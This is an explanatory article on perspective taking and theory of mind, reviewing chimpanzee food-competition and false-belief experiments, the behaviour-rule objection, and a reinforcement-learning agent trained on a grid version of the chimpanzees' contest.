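# Perspective taking in artificial agents: what it means for an AI to model what another agent knows

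## What perspective taking is, and what can be mistaken for it

Perspective taking is the ability to account for what another agent sees, knows or believes, especially when it differs from one's own view. For example, a driver takes a cyclist's perspective when she slows down because the cyclist ahead has not looked round. Perspective taking is part of theory of mind, the wider ability to attribute mental states such as goals, knowledge and beliefs to others and use them to predict behaviour. Psychologists have studied both in children and animals for decades, and computer scientists now study them in artificial agents, which are programs that choose actions or produce text. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) describes the basic form of the ability as knowing what the other agent does or does not know.

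The phrase "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who worked with chimpanzees. They said an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because mental states cannot be observed directly and can be used to make predictions. Experimenters cannot observe these states either, which makes the ability hard to test for. They see only behaviour, and behaviour that fits a theory of mind may have a much simpler cause.

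### Seeing, knowing, not knowing and believing falsely

An agent may face an object without registering it. In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, Call and Tomasello (2008) therefore count an agent as seeing something only if it registers the thing in a way that affects what it does. It knows something if it registered the fact earlier and the information still guides it, as when an animal heads for food that is now out of sight. An agent's knowledge state is the set of facts it has had the means to learn, which is usually smaller than the set of all facts. The agent is ignorant of any fact outside that set, and it has a false belief if it takes something untrue to be true.

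Ignorance and false belief are easy to confuse because the agent lacks the truth in both cases, but they lead to different behaviour. Someone who has no idea where the keys are might look anywhere, while someone who wrongly thinks they are in the coat will look there. In *Factive Theory of Mind*, Phillips and Norby mark the difference with a term from linguistics, "factive". Seeing and knowing are factive because nobody can see or know something that isn't true, but believing is not, because people can believe something false. To represent another agent as ignorant, an observer only has to leave something out of its picture of that agent's mind, whereas to represent a false belief it has to include something that it takes to be untrue.

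The other agent can also be the one who knows more. A man who was out of the room while his sister hid a present does not know where it is, but he knows that she does. Phillips and Norby point out that he cannot represent this by adding the present's location to his picture of her mind, because he does not know the location. He needs several possible pictures, one for each hiding place. They say that psychologists have barely studied this case.

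Psychologists also divide perspective taking into two levels. Level 1 is judging whether another agent sees or knows of something, as when a host notices that flowers block a guest's view of the salt. Level 2 is judging how the thing appears to them. For example, a 6 on a card lying flat on the table looks like a 9 to the person on the other side.

How people manage level 2 is less clear than the example suggests. Cole, Millett and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective-Taking*, complain that the field has no theory of what representing another's viewpoint amounts to. They point out that most people can say how a scene looks to someone behind a red filter, but not how it looks through a red and a blue filter held together. If people could call up another person's view, the second question should be no harder than the first, so when they correctly answer "red" to the first, they may be relying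 more on general knowledge about filters than on an inner picture.

### Where the false-belief task came from

Premack and Woodruff showed a chimpanzee named Sarah four short videotapes of a human actor trying to get bananas that were out of reach. After each tape, she chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on one problem, in which the actor had to lift cement blocks out of a box before moving it. Premack and Woodruff proposed that Sarah attributed to the actor both a purpose (he wants the bananas) and knowledge (he knows how to get them).

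They also offered other explanations. Sarah may have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the picture that completed it. Or she may have put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would have done, which they called "empathy". On this account, she understands the actor's purpose but infers nothing about what he knows. They suggested checking for this by changing the actor. If Sarah's choices stay the same whoever is on the screen, she is basing them on what she would do herself.

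Several philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, pressed the point further in commentaries on the article, arguing that Sarah's own knowledge of which tool solves which problem was enough to explain her choices. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, restate the argument with chocolate. Suppose A knows there is chocolate in the basket and watches B hunt for food. A correctly expects B to look in the basket, but A can predict this just from knowing the chocolate is there, without any view about B's mind.

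The philosophers' remedy was a case in which the right prediction follows from a mistaken belief and not from the facts. Wimmer and Perner (1983) built the first such false-belief task for children. A character puts an object in one place and leaves, someone else moves it, and the child says where the character will look for it. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) simplified the story into the best-known version, with characters called Sally and Anne. Children typically pass from about age four. Younger children tend to name the place where the object really is, an egocentric error in which they assume Sally knows what they know.

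Failure on this task is hard to interpret. Bloom and German describe a variant that does not involve beliefs, in which someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child says what the photograph shows. Three-year-olds fail that as well, so part of their difficulty may be setting aside the present facts for any purpose. Phillips and Norby argue that a creature that keeps track of who knows what already has a theory of mind, and that requiring it to represent false beliefs as well is like denying that infants represent number until they can handle negative numbers. They seem right about the concept, but this does not make false-belief tests less useful, because success on one still rules out the explanation that defeated the inference from Sarah's photographs.

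### A formal statement

The world is in state s, and agent j observes only part of it, oⱼ = Oⱼ(s). Agent i has its own belief about the state, bᵢ, and a separate estimate of what j believes, bᵢⱼ, called the attributed belief. Agent i predicts j's action by working out what j would do, given j's goals, if j believed bᵢⱼ. Agent i then chooses its own action using both bᵢ and that prediction.

Agent i's behavior shows perspective taking only when its own belief (bᵢ) differs from the belief it attributes to agent j (bᵢⱼ), and i acts on bᵢⱼ in whatever depends on j. If the two beliefs are the same, an agent that has a single belief and uses it for everybody would behave identically.

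Phillips and Norby give a version with sets of propositions, which they call maps. Write Mᵢ for everything that i takes to be true and Mᵢⱼ for everything that i takes j to hold true. Then:

- with no theory of mind, p ∈ Mᵢⱼ if and only if p ∈ Mᵢ, so there is in effect one map;
- with a grasp of ignorance, some p ∈ Mᵢ is missing from Mᵢⱼ, but the two maps never contradict each other;
- with a grasp of false belief, some p ∈ Mᵢⱼ has its negation in Mᵢ.

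One account sets two requirements for a theory of mind. The first is tracking, which means that Mᵢⱼ, agent i's map of what agent j understands, must change when j's understanding changes. The second is separation, which means that i's own map and its map of j can each change without changing the other. The proposed test, the diverse-knowledge task, checks for both without involving a false belief. The subject watches someone hide a banana in one of two boxes in each of two rooms, while the other agent can see only into Room 2. A subject with two maps goes straight to the right box in either room. It expects the other agent to choose the right box in Room 2, but has no expectation about the agent's choice in Room 1. A single map could not produce both the subject's own choices and its expectations of the other agent.

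### One move of food, four predictions

There are two boxes, A and B, with food in A. An observer and a competitor both want the food. While the competitor is away, someone moves the food from A to B. When the competitor comes back, which box will the observer expect it to try?

That depends on how the observer forms its expectation. It might project its own knowledge and expect the competitor to go wherever the food is. It might use a gaze rule and expect the competitor to go to whichever box the competitor is facing. An observer that tracks ignorance notices that the competitor missed something, stops assuming it knows where the food is, and has no expectation about which box it will try. An observer that tracks false belief expects the competitor to act on what it last saw. The entries below show which box each observer expects the competitor to try.

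| What happens | Projects own knowledge | Gaze rule | Tracks ignorance | Tracks false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor watches the move to B, then faces B | B | B | B | B |
| Competitor is away for the move, returns facing B | B | B | either | A |
| Competitor is away for the move, returns facing A | B | A | either | A |
| Competitor never sees where the food is, returns facing B | B | B | either | either |
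| Food goes to B and back to A while the competitor is away; it returns facing B | A | B | either | A |

The first row can't distinguish the observers, because all four give the same answer. The second and third rows together can: one observer answers B and then B, one answers B and then A, one has no preference in either row, and one answers A in both. Without the second row, the gaze rule would look the same as an understanding of false belief. The fourth row tests whether the answer A came from what the competitor had seen rather than from a standing preference for the first box. Call and Tomasello give considerable weight to the contrast between a competitor that saw nothing and one misled by a move it didn't see. An observer that understands false belief can be nearly certain what the misled competitor will do, but can only guess about the other.

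The last row is included because of a cruder rule, not listed in the table, that whoever was absent will choose the wrong box. With two boxes, A is the only wrong box after the move, so this rule gives the same answer as an understanding of false belief. The answers differ if the food is moved back to A, because the rule then predicts B. They can also differ if there is a third, empty box, since the rule allows either wrong box, while the false belief leads only to A.

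Psychologists call the rule perceptual access reasoning, and they still disagree about whether four- and five-year-olds use it. Pesch, Semenov and Carlson (2020), in *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*, describe an earlier experiment in which 65 per cent of five-year-olds failed when there were three locations, compared with 36 per cent when there were two. A later replication found no such drop, and the researchers attributed the earlier result to the yes-or-no wording of its questions. Pesch and colleagues tested 85 children with open questions, and the children still did worse on the harder versions and on the moved-and-moved-back control.

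In the most recent reply in this dispute, *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026) argue that children attribute beliefs from about four and fail the control because the question is so easy that it sounds like a trick. In one condition of their experiment, a single story contained one character with a true belief and another with a false one. A child who goes by the facts gets only the first character right, while one who reasons "absent, therefore wrong" gets only the second. Children who had already passed a false-belief test got at least 75 per cent correct on the true-belief question in every age group. Rakoczy and Schidelko concede that this analysis was formally exploratory and that their main comparison fitted both accounts. The controls are useful for testing artificial agents even if the dispute about children remains unsettled,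 because a tester who uses only the two-box story cannot tell belief tracking from the cruder rule.

### Why the ability pays

An animal can exploit what its rival does not know. Santos and colleagues tested this in 2006 with free-ranging macaques, in an experiment that Phillips and Norby describe. Each monkey could steal a grape from one of two boxes with bells on their lids, but the experimenters had removed the ringers from one set of bells. When the human guarding the boxes had his head between his knees, 12 of the 14 monkeys that tried went for the silent box. When he was looking straight at them, silence gave no advantage, and 11 of 16 went for the noisy one. If the monkeys had simply preferred quiet boxes, they would still have favored the silent one when he was watching.

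Perspective taking is useful in cooperation because partners seldom have the same information. A partner who lacks a fact may be unable to do its share, and telling it what it already knows wastes effort on both sides. Even one-year-olds seem to take into account what a partner knows. In a study by Liszkowski and colleagues that Phillips and Norby also describe, an adult searched for an object that had been moved. The infants pointed to its new location when the adult had not seen the move, but showed no such preference when the adult had seen it, even though the adult searched just as unsuccessfully in both cases.

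Communication requires perspective taking because the right message depends on what the speaker knows and the listener doesn't. Bloom and German cite an experiment by O'Neill in which two-year-olds watched someone put a toy on a high shelf and later had to ask a parent for help. They named the toy and gestured towards the shelf more often if the parent had been out of the room when it was put there. A listener, in turn, has to work out what the speaker could have meant given what the speaker knows. Labash and colleagues note that some theorists go further and treat the recognition that someone is trying to communicate as the basis of language, with the decoding of words built on top.

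### Two kinds of artificial agent

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, often a simple game, receives a numerical reward for some outcomes, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward over time. Nobody tells it what other agents know. If tracking what they know raises the reward, training may produce an agent that does so, or one that uses a shortcut to get the same reward.

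A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical connections. Developers train it on huge quantities of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The chatbots most people have used are language models trained further to follow instructions, and they write an answer by adding one such piece at a time. Their training text contains many examples of people deceiving, misinforming and misunderstanding one another, as well as a lot of writing about psychology.

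### Simpler processes that pass for perspective taking

The oldest behavior mistaken for perspective taking is egocentric guessing, in which an agent assumes that everyone knows what it knows. That assumption is correct whenever they do, which is much of the time in daily life. A high score on a mixed set of questions is therefore weak evidence of perspective taking until someone separates out the cases in which the two parties' knowledge differs. The photographs used to test the chimpanzee Sarah included no such cases.

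Behaviour rules are harder to exclude. A behaviour rule links an observable cue to an expected action with no mental state in between, and the gaze rule in the table is a very simple one. A slightly richer rule is to expect the competitor at the box it was facing when food last went in. This reproduces the false-belief column in every row, so no amount of testing with those five conditions could expose it. Call and Tomasello grant that one can nearly always concoct a rule for a single experiment. They answer that such rules become implausible once a subject copes with many unfamiliar situations, each of which would need a new rule. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, had argued that an animal skilled at generalising over behaviour might do everything that a mind reader does, with humans merely adding a layer of mental explanation. The problem is, if anything, worse for artificial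 agents, because training can run to millions of episodes, which gives them ample opportunity to learn a rule that fits only the game. However, researchers can choose which situations an artificial agent meets in training and hold others back, which they cannot do with a wild-born chimpanzee.

Partners who learn together develop conventions, which can be mistaken for perspective taking. Suppose two programs play a card game in which each sees only the other's hand, and over many games a hint about colour has come to mean "play your newest card". When one program gives the hint and the other plays the card, the second is following a learned signal, though it seems to have worked out what its partner knew and why its partner gave the hint. If it then plays with an equally skilled partner that has different habits, it no longer seems to have this insight.

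Language models in particular can pass a false-belief test by repeating familiar text. Phillips and Norby estimated in 2018, from what they called a highly informal search, that well over 8,000 papers use or discuss the test. A large share of the written record therefore includes the Sally and Anne story many times over, usually with the answer, and a model trained on it can answer "the basket" without tracking what Sally knows. A tester can check for this by changing a detail that reverses the answer but leaves the wording almost intact, such as making the box transparent so that Sally sees the chocolate as soon as she walks in. A model that tracks what Sally knows should now answer "the box", while one that repeats the familiar story will still answer "the basket".

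## Chimpanzees competing for food, and the dispute over what they understand

In the 1990s Povinelli and Eddy let chimpanzees beg for food from one of two people. The chimpanzees preferred someone facing them to someone with her back turned, but they begged as readily from a person with a bucket over her head as from one who could see them. From results like this, Tomasello and Call concluded in 1997 that chimpanzees do not understand what others see or know. They later changed their minds, largely because of experiments in which chimpanzees competed for food.

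Field observers had described more impressive behaviour. Jane Goodall reported that a chimpanzee spotted fruit in a tree but did not take it or look at it again until the others had left. Hare, Call and their colleagues suspected that the laboratory tasks were at fault, because many relied on a human telling a chimpanzee about food. Chimpanzees hardly ever help one another in this way, but they compete for food constantly.

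### Food that only one animal can see

In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, Hare, Call and colleagues (2000) put two chimpanzees in rooms on either side of a third room. (Conspecifics are members of the same species.) One chimpanzee was dominant, meaning it normally won contests over food, and the other was subordinate. Each could look under its partly raised door into the middle room, where an experimenter had put two pieces of food. One piece lay in the open and the other on the subordinate's side of a small barrier, where the dominant could not see it. The experimenters then let both animals in. Dominants took nearly all the food they could see and reach, but subordinates often got the hidden piece.

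A subordinate could favour the food hidden from the dominant without understanding what the dominant saw, simply by watching which piece the dominant was heading for and taking the other. Hare and colleagues gave the subordinate a small head start so that it had to choose before the dominant came in. On some trials they also shut the dominant's door completely, so that the subordinate could not watch its rival through the gap. Subordinates still favoured the hidden food. Labash and colleagues later rebuilt this contest as a computer game for artificial agents.

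Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, repeated the contest with seven other chimpanzees and got a less clear result. They recorded both which piece the subordinate reached for first and which it ended up with. Only the first reach shows what the subordinate chose, since it may end up with the hidden piece just because the dominant took the visible one. Subordinates tended to end up with the hidden food, but in three versions of the test they showed no significant preference for it in their first reach.

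Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli suspected that any preference for the hidden piece came from a habit of feeding near walls and other structures, which low-ranking animals might pick up when stronger ones occupy the open ground. To test this, they turned the barrier sideways so that it stood next to one piece of food and hid nothing. The subordinate favoured one piece over the other in 14 pairings, and in 10 of these it favoured the piece by the barrier. When the barrier blocked the dominant's view of one piece, the subordinate favoured that piece in 9 of 14 such pairings. Neither preference appeared again when they repeated the experiment, so they had little evidence for the feeding habit either.

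The size of the room may explain the disagreement. The replication used a room of 2.6 by 1.8 metres, against 3 by 3 in the original, and put the pieces of food closer together because a preprint of the earlier paper had given the wrong distance. Braeuer, Call and Tomasello, in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, later found that subordinates do target the hidden piece in some contests, but that the space in which the animals compete is critical, which suggests that the effect is real but sensitive to the experimental setup.

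### What the dominant saw a moment ago

Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, tested whether subordinates also keep track of what a dominant saw earlier. They always put one piece of fruit on the subordinate's side of one of two opaque cloth bags, and varied only the dominant's experience. The subordinate watched the whole hiding and saw whether the dominant's door was open at the time. When it chose, it faced the same scene in every condition, with two bags, the fruit behind one of them, and a closed door across the room.

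| Condition | What the dominant saw | What the dominant could know |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | Nothing | It is ignorant of the fruit's place |
| Control for uninformed | The fruit going behind a bag | It knows the place |
| Misinformed | The fruit going behind one bag, but not its later move to the other | It has a false belief |
| Control for misinformed | Both the hiding and the move | It knows the place |

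Nine chimpanzees served as subordinates. Hare and colleagues matched them with higher-ranking groupmates to make 33 pairs, and each pair had four trials in each condition. They also mixed in trials where the fruit was in plain view and the subordinate had no head start, so that subordinates would not learn to expect one.

Subordinates got more of the fruit when the dominant was uninformed or misinformed than in the matching control. Both comparisons gave T = 36 (N = 8, P < 0.01) on the Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences between each animal's two scores. Thirty-six is the highest value possible with eight animals, so every animal whose scores differed did better in the predicted condition. The scores did not change reliably over the four sessions, which counts against the idea that the subordinates learned a trick during the experiment.

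A dominant that watches the hiding may also glare and frighten the subordinate off. That would explain the uninformed result, since those dominants sat behind a closed door and could not do this. It less easily explains the misinformed result, because the dominant watched the first hiding in both the misinformed condition and its control. The dominant might have marked the first bag as its own by staring at it, but Hare and colleagues had looked for such an effect in their earlier study. They found that subordinates chose at random when only the dominant could see the food, so the subordinates were not reading its location from the dominant's behaviour.

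The amount of fruit a subordinate gets is a flawed measure, though, much as it was in the earlier contest. A dominant that doesn't know where the fruit is may go to the wrong bag, leaving the fruit to the subordinate even if the subordinate took no account of what the dominant knew. A better measure is how often subordinates stayed in their own cage for the full 30 seconds before the dominant's door opened. They did this more often when the dominant had seen the fruit hidden than when it was uninformed (T = 33, N = 8, P < 0.05). In the misinformed comparison, only four animals behaved differently between conditions, all in the predicted direction, and four are too few for the test to reach significance (P = 0.063). The evidence that subordinates can tell an informed rival from an ignorant one is therefore stronger than the evidence that they notice when a rival has not seen the fruit being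 moved.

In another experiment, with eight subordinates, a dominant watched the fruit being hidden, and then its door stayed shut for 90 seconds. On half the trials, a second dominant that had not seen the hiding replaced it during the wait. The subordinate saw which dominant was there before choosing. Subordinates got more fruit when they faced the newcomer (T = 28, N = 7, P < 0.01). The hiding was the same on every trial, so they could not have been reacting to that alone. If the difference came from the subordinates' choices, they were keeping track of which individual had watched. But they could also have got more fruit because the newcomer did not know where it was, and the difference in how often they held back was not significant.

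In a further experiment with two pieces of fruit, the dominant knew where only one was. Subordinates showed no reliable preference for the other piece. Hare and colleagues attributed this to the set-up. There was fruit behind both bags, so neither choice was wrong, and eight of the ten dominants had started following the subordinate to whichever bag it approached, so what the dominants had seen didn't matter. They also acknowledged that keeping track of two pieces might be too much for a chimpanzee. These explanations are reasonable, but this was also the only one of the three experiments in which the subordinate had to choose between two places rather than decide whether to go.

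Hare and colleagues cautiously credited chimpanzees with level 1 perspective taking but not level 2. They suggested that a subordinate might use a "rewind strategy", remembering which rival was watching when the fruit was placed and then acting as if that rival were looking at the scene now.

### Knowledge without false belief

The misinformed condition matters because it allows the same comparison as the two-box table, between a competitor that saw nothing and one misled when the food was moved. Only a subordinate that understood false belief could expect the misled dominant to go to the empty bag.

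In their 2008 review, Call and Tomasello argued that a subordinate that understood false belief should have done almost perfectly in the misinformed condition, but subordinates did no better there than in the uninformed condition. With only nine animals, this is weak evidence on its own. The prediction may also have been too strong, because a misled dominant that finds nothing behind one bag can still turn to the other. But Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) found the same pattern in a different game, in which two chimpanzees competed for food hidden in buckets. The chimpanzees treated a misled rival as merely ignorant, while six-year-old children handled both ignorance and false belief.

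Call and Tomasello concluded that chimpanzees have a "perception–goal psychology", meaning that they expect another individual to act on what that individual wants and has perceived. Humans have a "belief–desire psychology", so they also expect others to act on their beliefs, even when those beliefs are false. No experiment had yet shown that chimpanzees understand that others can act on false beliefs.

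### The behaviour-rule objection

Povinelli and Vonk thought that even this was too generous. Their objection in *Chimpanzee minds*, which Penn and Povinelli pressed again in 2007, also goes by the name of the logical problem. It runs as follows:

1. A subordinate cannot observe seeing itself. To judge that a dominant has seen the fruit, it needs evidence that it can observe, such as the dominant's presence, the way it is facing and an open line between its eyes and the fruit.
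2. The same evidence predicts what the dominant will do, because animals that were present and facing food tend to go for it.
3. Chimpanzees are good at picking up regularities of this kind, whether or not they understand minds.
4. A subordinate can therefore go straight from the evidence to the expected action. If it also thinks "she saw the fruit", its prediction stays the same.

The objection applies to every condition in the 2001 study. A subordinate can hold back if the dominant was present and facing the fruit when the fruit was put in its current place, and go ahead otherwise. That rule fits the uninformed and misinformed conditions, both controls, and the swapped competitor, provided the subordinate remembers which individual was there. Adding more controls does not help, because any new control has to give the subordinate some observable sign of what the dominant can see, and the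 subordinate could respond to that sign directly.

Hare and colleagues had chosen competition over food because chimpanzees face it all the time. Povinelli and Vonk replied that this makes it the worst task for testing whether chimpanzees understand minds, because evolution is most likely to have given them specialised rules about behaviour in situations they face so often.

Call and Tomasello answered by citing a range of experiments. In one, a human competitor sat in a booth, and chimpanzees had to reach for food through either a clear tunnel, where she could see the arm, or an opaque one. They reached more through the opaque tunnel, even though they could not see her. In another, she had her head between her knees and would look up at a noise. From the first trials, chimpanzees preferred a tunnel with a silent door to one with a noisy door. A rule about which way a rival is facing explains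 neither result, and chimpanzees could have learned a separate rule for each only if they had already had the relevant experiences. The idea that chimpanzees know what others see and hear explains all the cases. Call and Tomasello add that anyone who applies the objection consistently must also deny this understanding to human infants, since many infant experiments have the same design.

Suppose ten kinds of evidence bear on whether a rival knows about some food, and ten of the chimpanzee's decisions depend on whether the rival knows. Separate rules connecting each kind of evidence to each decision could require a hundred links. A chimpanzee with a single internal state that stands for "this rival knows" needs only twenty, ten from the evidence to the state and ten from the state to the decisions.

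This is a good argument against a long list of unconnected rules, but Povinelli and Vonk do not rely on such a list. They accept that chimpanzees form abstract internal representations, and dispute only whether any of these are about minds. An abstraction about behaviour could save as many links as a concept of knowing, but it would have to cover both sight and sound, persist after the rival has looked away, and apply to the right individual. An internal state that did all this would explain most of what we ordinarily explain by saying that someone "knows" something, so the dispute would then be partly about what to call it.

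### Testing with the animal's own experience

Povinelli and Vonk proposed an experiment that could settle the dispute, adapted from a suggestion by Cecilia Heyes. A chimpanzee puts a red bucket over its head and finds that everything goes dark, then puts on a blue one that it can see through. Next, it meets two people wearing the buckets and can beg from one of them. The colour is arbitrary, and the chimpanzee has never watched anyone behave with a bucket on, so it can't have learned a rule about bucket wearers. If it begs from the person in the blue bucket, it must be drawing on its own experience of wearing that bucket. Researchers call this the goggles test, after a version with mirrored goggles that look alike except for the colour of their rims.

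Eighteen-month-old infants pass a similar test. Meltzoff and Brooks gave them either ordinary blindfolds or trick ones they could see through, and infants who had worn the trick kind were more likely to follow the gaze of a blindfolded adult. Vonk and Povinelli tested chimpanzees using buckets with visors and got a negative result.

In *The goggles experiment*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) first adapted the infant test for 25 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. Each chimpanzee learned on one day that a face mask was opaque and on another that a similar mask was see-through. An experimenter then held up the mask and turned towards a toy. The chimpanzees looked where the experimenter was facing on about 60 per cent of trials, whichever kind of mask they had experienced. Karg and colleagues suggest that gaze following may be too automatic in chimpanzees to reveal what they understand.

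They then had chimpanzees compete with a human, who sat behind two boxes of food and pulled the food away whenever she saw a hand reaching in. One box had an opaque lid and the other had a fly-screen lid. While the lids were open, the chimpanzee could see through the screen. Once they were closed, both looked opaque from the chimpanzee's side, but the human could still see through the screen. A chimpanzee that used its earlier experience of seeing through the screen to infer what she could see would steal from the box with the opaque lid.

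The 18 chimpanzees in this test did so slightly more often than chance. When Karg and colleagues pooled this condition with one that used a plainly transparent lid, the average was about 56 per cent, which is fewer than two choices above chance over 24 trials. The result for the screen lid was statistically significant (P = 0.036), and the preference disappeared in a control in which the human left the room. However, that control paired the opaque lid with the transparent one, not the screen, so it does not show whether chimpanzees avoid a screen lid when nobody is watching. The chimpanzees could also have learned which lid to choose from the human's reactions, although their choices did not improve over the trials.

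Csibra and Lurz doubt that even a clear success would settle the matter, because a chimpanzee may not think of its own seeing as a mental state. It may register only that there is a clear line between its eyes and an object. It could then have learned that the screen leaves such a line open, and expected the human to respond to anything at the other end. Karg and colleagues accept this possibility, but reply that the screen looked opaque to the chimpanzee when it chose, so it might have had to imagine the lid from the human's side, which would be level 2 perspective taking. But it might instead have remembered which lid was see-through.

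### Later tests of false belief

Call and Tomasello's negative conclusion about whether chimpanzees understand false beliefs did not last. *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017) describes a 2016 experiment by Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, including Call and Tomasello, in which great apes passed a false-belief test designed for infants too young to talk. The test measures where the subject looks in anticipation of what an agent will do.

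Apes have also passed a test that requires them to act. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* reports that apes help a person differently depending on whether that person's belief is true or false. This result is harder to interpret as understanding false belief specifically, since an ape might help differently just because it registers that the person missed something. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a 2023 review, separates both kinds of test from classic ones such as the Sally and Anne story, whose usual form apes cannot take because it requires a verbal answer.

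The looking test is still open to the behaviour-rule objection, because an ape might have learned that agents search where they last faced an object. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, therefore combined it with the goggles test. One group of apes learned that a barrier blocked the view, and another learned that it could be seen through. Both groups then watched an agent behave identically around the barrier, but their expectations about the agent differed according to what they themselves had experienced. A rule based on the agent's behaviour alone could not have produced this difference.

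*Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (2024) reports that the same approach gave a negative result in dogs, which are also socially skilled. For apes, the 2019 experiment is the strongest evidence so far, but it does not answer Csibra and Lurz. An ape could learn from its own experience that a barrier blocks lines of sight, and expect agents to search wherever an object was when they last had a clear line to it. Kano said in Kyoto University's *Apes are shown to rely on self-experience to anticipate others' actions* (2019) that the team planned to test further explanations that do not involve reading minds.

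## A reinforcement-learning agent given the chimpanzees' task

The behaviour-rule objection is easier to examine in an artificial agent, because its trainers control everything it experiences. Aru and Vicente (2018), in *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?*, argued for using such agents to study mindreading (their term for theory of mind), because a researcher can change one component at a time and see the effect. They chose the chimpanzees' food contest as a starting point because it needs no language and has a clear goal that reinforcement learning can reward.

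Aru and Vicente did not expect this approach to produce a full human theory of mind. Infants have innate biases towards faces, eyes and speech, which steer their learning towards other people. An artificial agent that learns only from points has no such biases, so they concluded that scaling up existing algorithms would probably not be enough. The game they helped build could not test that conclusion, because it contains almost nothing to attend to except the rival and the food.

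### One rival and one piece of food

Labash, Aru, Vicente and colleagues put a subordinate agent, a dominant agent and a piece of food on a grid of square cells. Only the subordinate learns and moves. The dominant is scripted and stays in its cell, facing north, south, east or west. Its field of view is 180 degrees, so it sees nothing behind it. The dominant and the food can appear anywhere in a five-by-five block of cells. The subordinate starts at the western edge of the grid, facing east, with both in view.

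The subordinate gains 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant cannot see and loses 1,000 for eating food that the dominant can see. The penalty stands in for the punishment a real dominant might inflict. The subordinate also loses 0.1 points at every time step, and an episode, or round, ends when it eats the food or after 100 steps. If the food is nine moves away, eating it brings 999.1 points if the dominant cannot see it and −1,000.9 if the dominant can, while staying away brings −10 either way. Going for the food therefore has a higher expected score than staying away once the odds that it is hidden are roughly even, so the subordinate has no reason to be especially cautious under these rewards.

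A small neural network controls the subordinate. Its input is a set of grids of ones and zeros, one marking the food's cell, another the dominant's, and so on, together with the direction the dominant is facing. A convolutional layer, which scans the grids for local patterns, feeds two ordinary layers and then a memory layer of 128 units. The memory layer (an LSTM, short for long short-term memory) carries information from one step to the next, which helps because the subordinate may turn away from the dominant or the food as it moves. The network then computes a value for each action a in the present state s:

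Q(s, a) = V(s) + [A(s, a) − max A(s, a′)]

V(s) estimates how much reward the agent can expect from state s, and A(s, a) measures the advantage of taking action a there. The maximum is over all available actions, so the term in brackets is zero for the best action, and that action's value is V(s).

The agent normally takes the action with the highest Q. Early in training it moves at random to try out different actions, and the share of random moves falls to one in ten by three-quarters of the way through training. Labash and colleagues trained each agent for 20 million steps, or at least 200,000 episodes, since no episode lasts longer than 100 steps.

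### Egocentric and allocentric coding

Labash and colleagues were interested mainly in which way of presenting the scene made the game easier to learn, and less in whether an agent could learn it. Egocentric coding gives every position relative to the agent itself (three cells ahead, one to the left), so the whole scene rotates when the agent turns. This sense of "egocentric" is unrelated to the egocentric error that young children make about Sally. Allocentric coding gives positions on a fixed map, as if seen from a camera on the ceiling, so when the agent moves, little changes except its own marker. Actions can also be egocentric (forward, backward, left or right) or allocentric (north, south, east or west).

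Animals see the world egocentrically, but their brains also build allocentric maps, in the hippocampus and elsewhere. Labash and colleagues thought perspective taking might be one use of these maps. What the dominant sees depends on where the food is relative to the dominant, regardless of where the subordinate is.

To test this without the complications of movement, they removed the memory layer and trained the rest of the network on labelled starting layouts to judge whether the dominant could see the food. With allocentric input, the network was right on over 90 per cent of held-out layouts within 4 epochs (passes through the training examples) and close to perfect by 20. With egocentric input, it reached only about 83 per cent after 20.

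The dominant can stand in any of 25 cells, the food can be in any of the other 24, and the dominant can face four ways, which makes 2,400 arrangements. By symmetry, the food is ahead of the dominant in 1,000 of them, behind it in 1,000, and level with it in 400. A network that always gave the more common answer would therefore be right 58 per cent of the time, whether or not the level cells count as visible. An accuracy of 83 per cent is well above that, but not impressive for such a simple relation.

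The subordinate can also start in any of the 11 rows in the egocentric version, which brings the total to 26,400 layouts. On a fixed, allocentric map, the dominant and the food stay in the same place whichever row the subordinate starts in. In egocentric input, they both shift sideways, so the network has to learn the same relation again in many positions. This is probably why allocentric input worked better.

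It also makes the test easier than it sounds. If the held-out fifth of the layouts was a random sample, nearly all of them matched a training layout in everything but the subordinate's row. A network with a fixed map could have answered largely from memory.

### When the agent has to act

The ranking reversed once the agent had to walk to the food. Labash and colleagues trained all four combinations of vision and action by reinforcement alone, then tested each agent from every possible starting layout. The fully egocentric agent took 93.38 per cent of the permitted food and avoided 99.3 per cent of the forbidden food. The fully allocentric agent took 78.49 per cent and avoided 95.89 per cent, and allocentric vision with egocentric actions gave similar results. Egocentric vision with allocentric actions did worst, taking only 32.59 per cent of the permitted food.

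An agent that both sees and moves egocentrically can reach the food with rules as simple as "food ahead, go forward". If it sees food ahead but has to choose between north and east, it needs to know which way it is facing, and egocentric input leaves that out. (It always starts facing east, so it could perhaps keep track of its turns in memory, but it would have to learn to do so.)

Labash and colleagues say that agents with allocentric vision also have to take their own orientation into account, but this is true only of the agent that moves egocentrically. An agent that uses compass moves just has to compare its own cell with the food's, though agents with egocentric vision don't need even this step.

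An agent that never moved would score 100 per cent at avoiding forbidden food, so permitted food is the better test, and there the agents fell short. Going for the food is worth the risk at roughly even odds, so an agent that was merely unsure what the dominant could see should have sometimes taken forbidden food and sometimes left permitted food. The weaker agents more likely had trouble turning what they saw into a route to the food.

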